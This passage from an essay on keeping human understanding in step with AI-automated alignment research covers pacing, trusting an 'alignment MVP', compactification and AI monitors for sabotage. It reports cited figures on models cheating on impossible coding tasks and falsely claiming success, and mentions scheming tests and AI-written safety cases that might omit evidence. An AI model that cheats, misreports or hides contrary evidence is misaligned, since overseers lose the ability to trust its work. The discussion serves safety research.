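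Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Others think he would slow down far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that many years are necessary, even if AI speeds up safety research, and wants an immediate pause while governments negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. Even if six more generations of Claude remain before AI becomes critically capable, which he considers optimistic, the delays would add up to only 12 weeks.

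A slowdown would help with the reading limit only if people used the extra time to understand more and their understanding made the next model safer. Researchers could test the first condition by planting flaws in a safety report and giving some reviewers a week to find them and others three months. If the reviewers with three months found no more flaws than those with a week, that would be strong evidence against slowing down for the sake of readers, though there might be other reasons to slow down.

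### Handing over to AI systems that have earned trust

Carlsmith worries that AI could speed up the development of more powerful systems while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. He therefore wants companies to try extremely hard to automate alignment research safely. He thinks their first goal should be an AI system that does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

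Carlsmith's best argument is that building an AI that can safely do alignment research is no harder than building a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build this more modest system and let it help with the rest. Otherwise, the more modest system might be their only way forward. It doesn't need to be smarter than every human expert, which makes its work easier to evaluate.

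He distinguishes this from a complete handover, in which people no longer do anything that matters to the safety or quality of the research. With an alignment MVP, people might still supervise by reading results as they appear and intervening only when they find a problem, so the research wouldn't have to wait for them. He also thinks slowing AI development remains extremely important, so his position is compatible with much of Amodei's.

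On this approach, people would spend less of their time reading individual pieces of research and more on judging whether the AI doing it deserves trust. They could study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't, and examine its internals for signs of deception. Carlsmith would start with research that people can test by experiment and use it to improve methods for judging conceptual research. If the plan works, a few hundred hours of testing a system could replace millions of hours of reading its work.

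A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that AI companies can ultimately judge their progress in making AI more powerful by objective measures such as revenue, while judging progress on alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Companies can also recover from failed attempts to make AI more powerful, but perhaps not from a failure of alignment. The dangerous research may therefore be easier to automate than the research that makes AI safe, however hard people try.

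Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training a system to win human approval mainly removes the errors reviewers notice, so reviewers catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose a model's papers contain ten errors each, and reviewers notice eight. If training removes seven of those eight, each paper has three errors left, and reviewers notice only one of them. The papers are much better and look more reliable, but reviewers now catch a third of the errors instead of 80%.

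AI systems also make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, which could reveal the test to the model being tested. They also cite companies' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these errors today, but they are easier to miss in harder research.

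*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early success could make people complacent. This matters because each generation of AI systems would help judge the next. If each judgement independently had a 98% chance of being right, there would be an 18% chance of at least one mistake in ten generations. A model wrongly judged safe would then help judge its successor.

People who hand over research to AI assume they can learn enough about a system from work they can grade to trust it on work they can't. Past success on easier questions is weak grounds for that trust. The two rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues are evidence against relying on such agents to interpret alignment experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a better test, in which AI systems work on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended. If systems that looked reliable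 on ordinary tasks often reached persuasive but wrong answers on these problems, people should not hand over the research to them.

### Reducing the research to a few ideas

People might also keep up if the important advances in alignment rest on a few ideas. They could learn those ideas and leave thousands of experiments unread, much as engineers learn Heaviside's four equations without reading Maxwell's original papers. Few people have defended this view at length, but the experiment by Chen and colleagues gives it some support.

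Their 1,601 papers contained far fewer ideas than that. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained a model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The methods became more complicated during each run, but among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and success was weaker or reversed. A researcher who learned only the few basic approaches might therefore miss little of importance.

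But the agents had all begun with the same survey of existing research, and Chen and colleagues think this is why they settled on similar methods. The agents may therefore have copied familiar ideas, and more original research might be harder to summarise. The faults were also well known, whereas understanding a new kind of deception may require a concept that nobody has yet invented.

Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification, a way to reduce a large body of research to something people could read. An AI system would study all the papers and write a small number of new ones that convey as much as possible of what the originals had established. A separate AI system would read only the new papers and try to predict the original conclusions. The better its predictions, the higher the new papers would score. Bowkis and colleagues list this as an idea for future research, not as a prediction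 that alignment will turn out to be simple.

The score would reward new papers for preserving the original conclusions, even false ones. If 900 of the 1,000 papers shared a mistake, a good compactification would preserve it. The new papers might also suit an AI reader better than a human one, for example by relying on knowledge only the AI has. Developers could reduce this second problem by testing some of the papers on people.

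On this view, most research can go unread as long as people fully absorb the few ideas behind it. Researchers could test this by teaching people those ideas and asking them to predict the results of new experiments, including some where the usual methods fail. Reading time would remain a serious limit if the teaching did little to improve their predictions, or if successful methods kept depending on thousands of details that no short account could capture.

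### Which alignment results people most need to understand

Whichever approach companies take, people should spend their limited reading time where errors would do the most damage and no simple check would catch them. The table applies this rule to five kinds of alignment result.

| Result | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that improves a safety score | Check | A program can score it on hidden tests |
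| Evidence that the score measures the right thing | Understand | Every result that uses the score depends on it |
| Evidence that an AI monitor catches sabotage | Understand | People rely on the monitor for work they don't read |
| The overall case that a new model is safe | Understand | A mistake may show up only after release |
| An experiment that affects no decision | Ignore | People can return to it if it becomes relevant |

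A test for deception might measure only whether a model lies when asked a direct question. A training method could then score very well even if the model could still mislead people by omission. Thousands of agents could improve that score without noticing the gap. One person who understood the test could find it, and her work would correct how people interpret every result based on the test.

If people read 1% of the research and rely on an AI monitor to check the rest, a fault in the monitor could affect what they believe about the other 99%. They therefore need to know which kinds of sabotage the developers tested the monitor against, and whether it is so similar to the AIs doing the research that it would miss the same things.

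People also need to see how the evidence for a model's safety fits together. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model isn't scheming, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues stress that this can happen even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Checking the papers' calculations one at a time won't reveal the shared assumption.

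This much reading is feasible. Suppose the case for releasing a model rests on 20 results that each take 50 hours to understand. Six people could study them all in about a month, well within Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Finishing within Anthropic's current period of 14 days, or ten working days, would take 13 people. Colleagues could then ask these readers about any result without studying it from the beginning.

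The harder problem is choosing the 20 results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an AI system picks them, people are trusting its judgement about what matters. People can instead work backwards from the conclusion that the model is safe. They would ask what must be true for it to hold, then what supports each of those claims, until they reach the results that the conclusion depends on. They would also need to look for evidence against the conclusion, since an AI system that wrote the case for safety might have left it out. If the case depended on 2,000 results, the six people would need more than eight years to understand them, and the company would have good reason to hold back the model until someone could make a simpler case.
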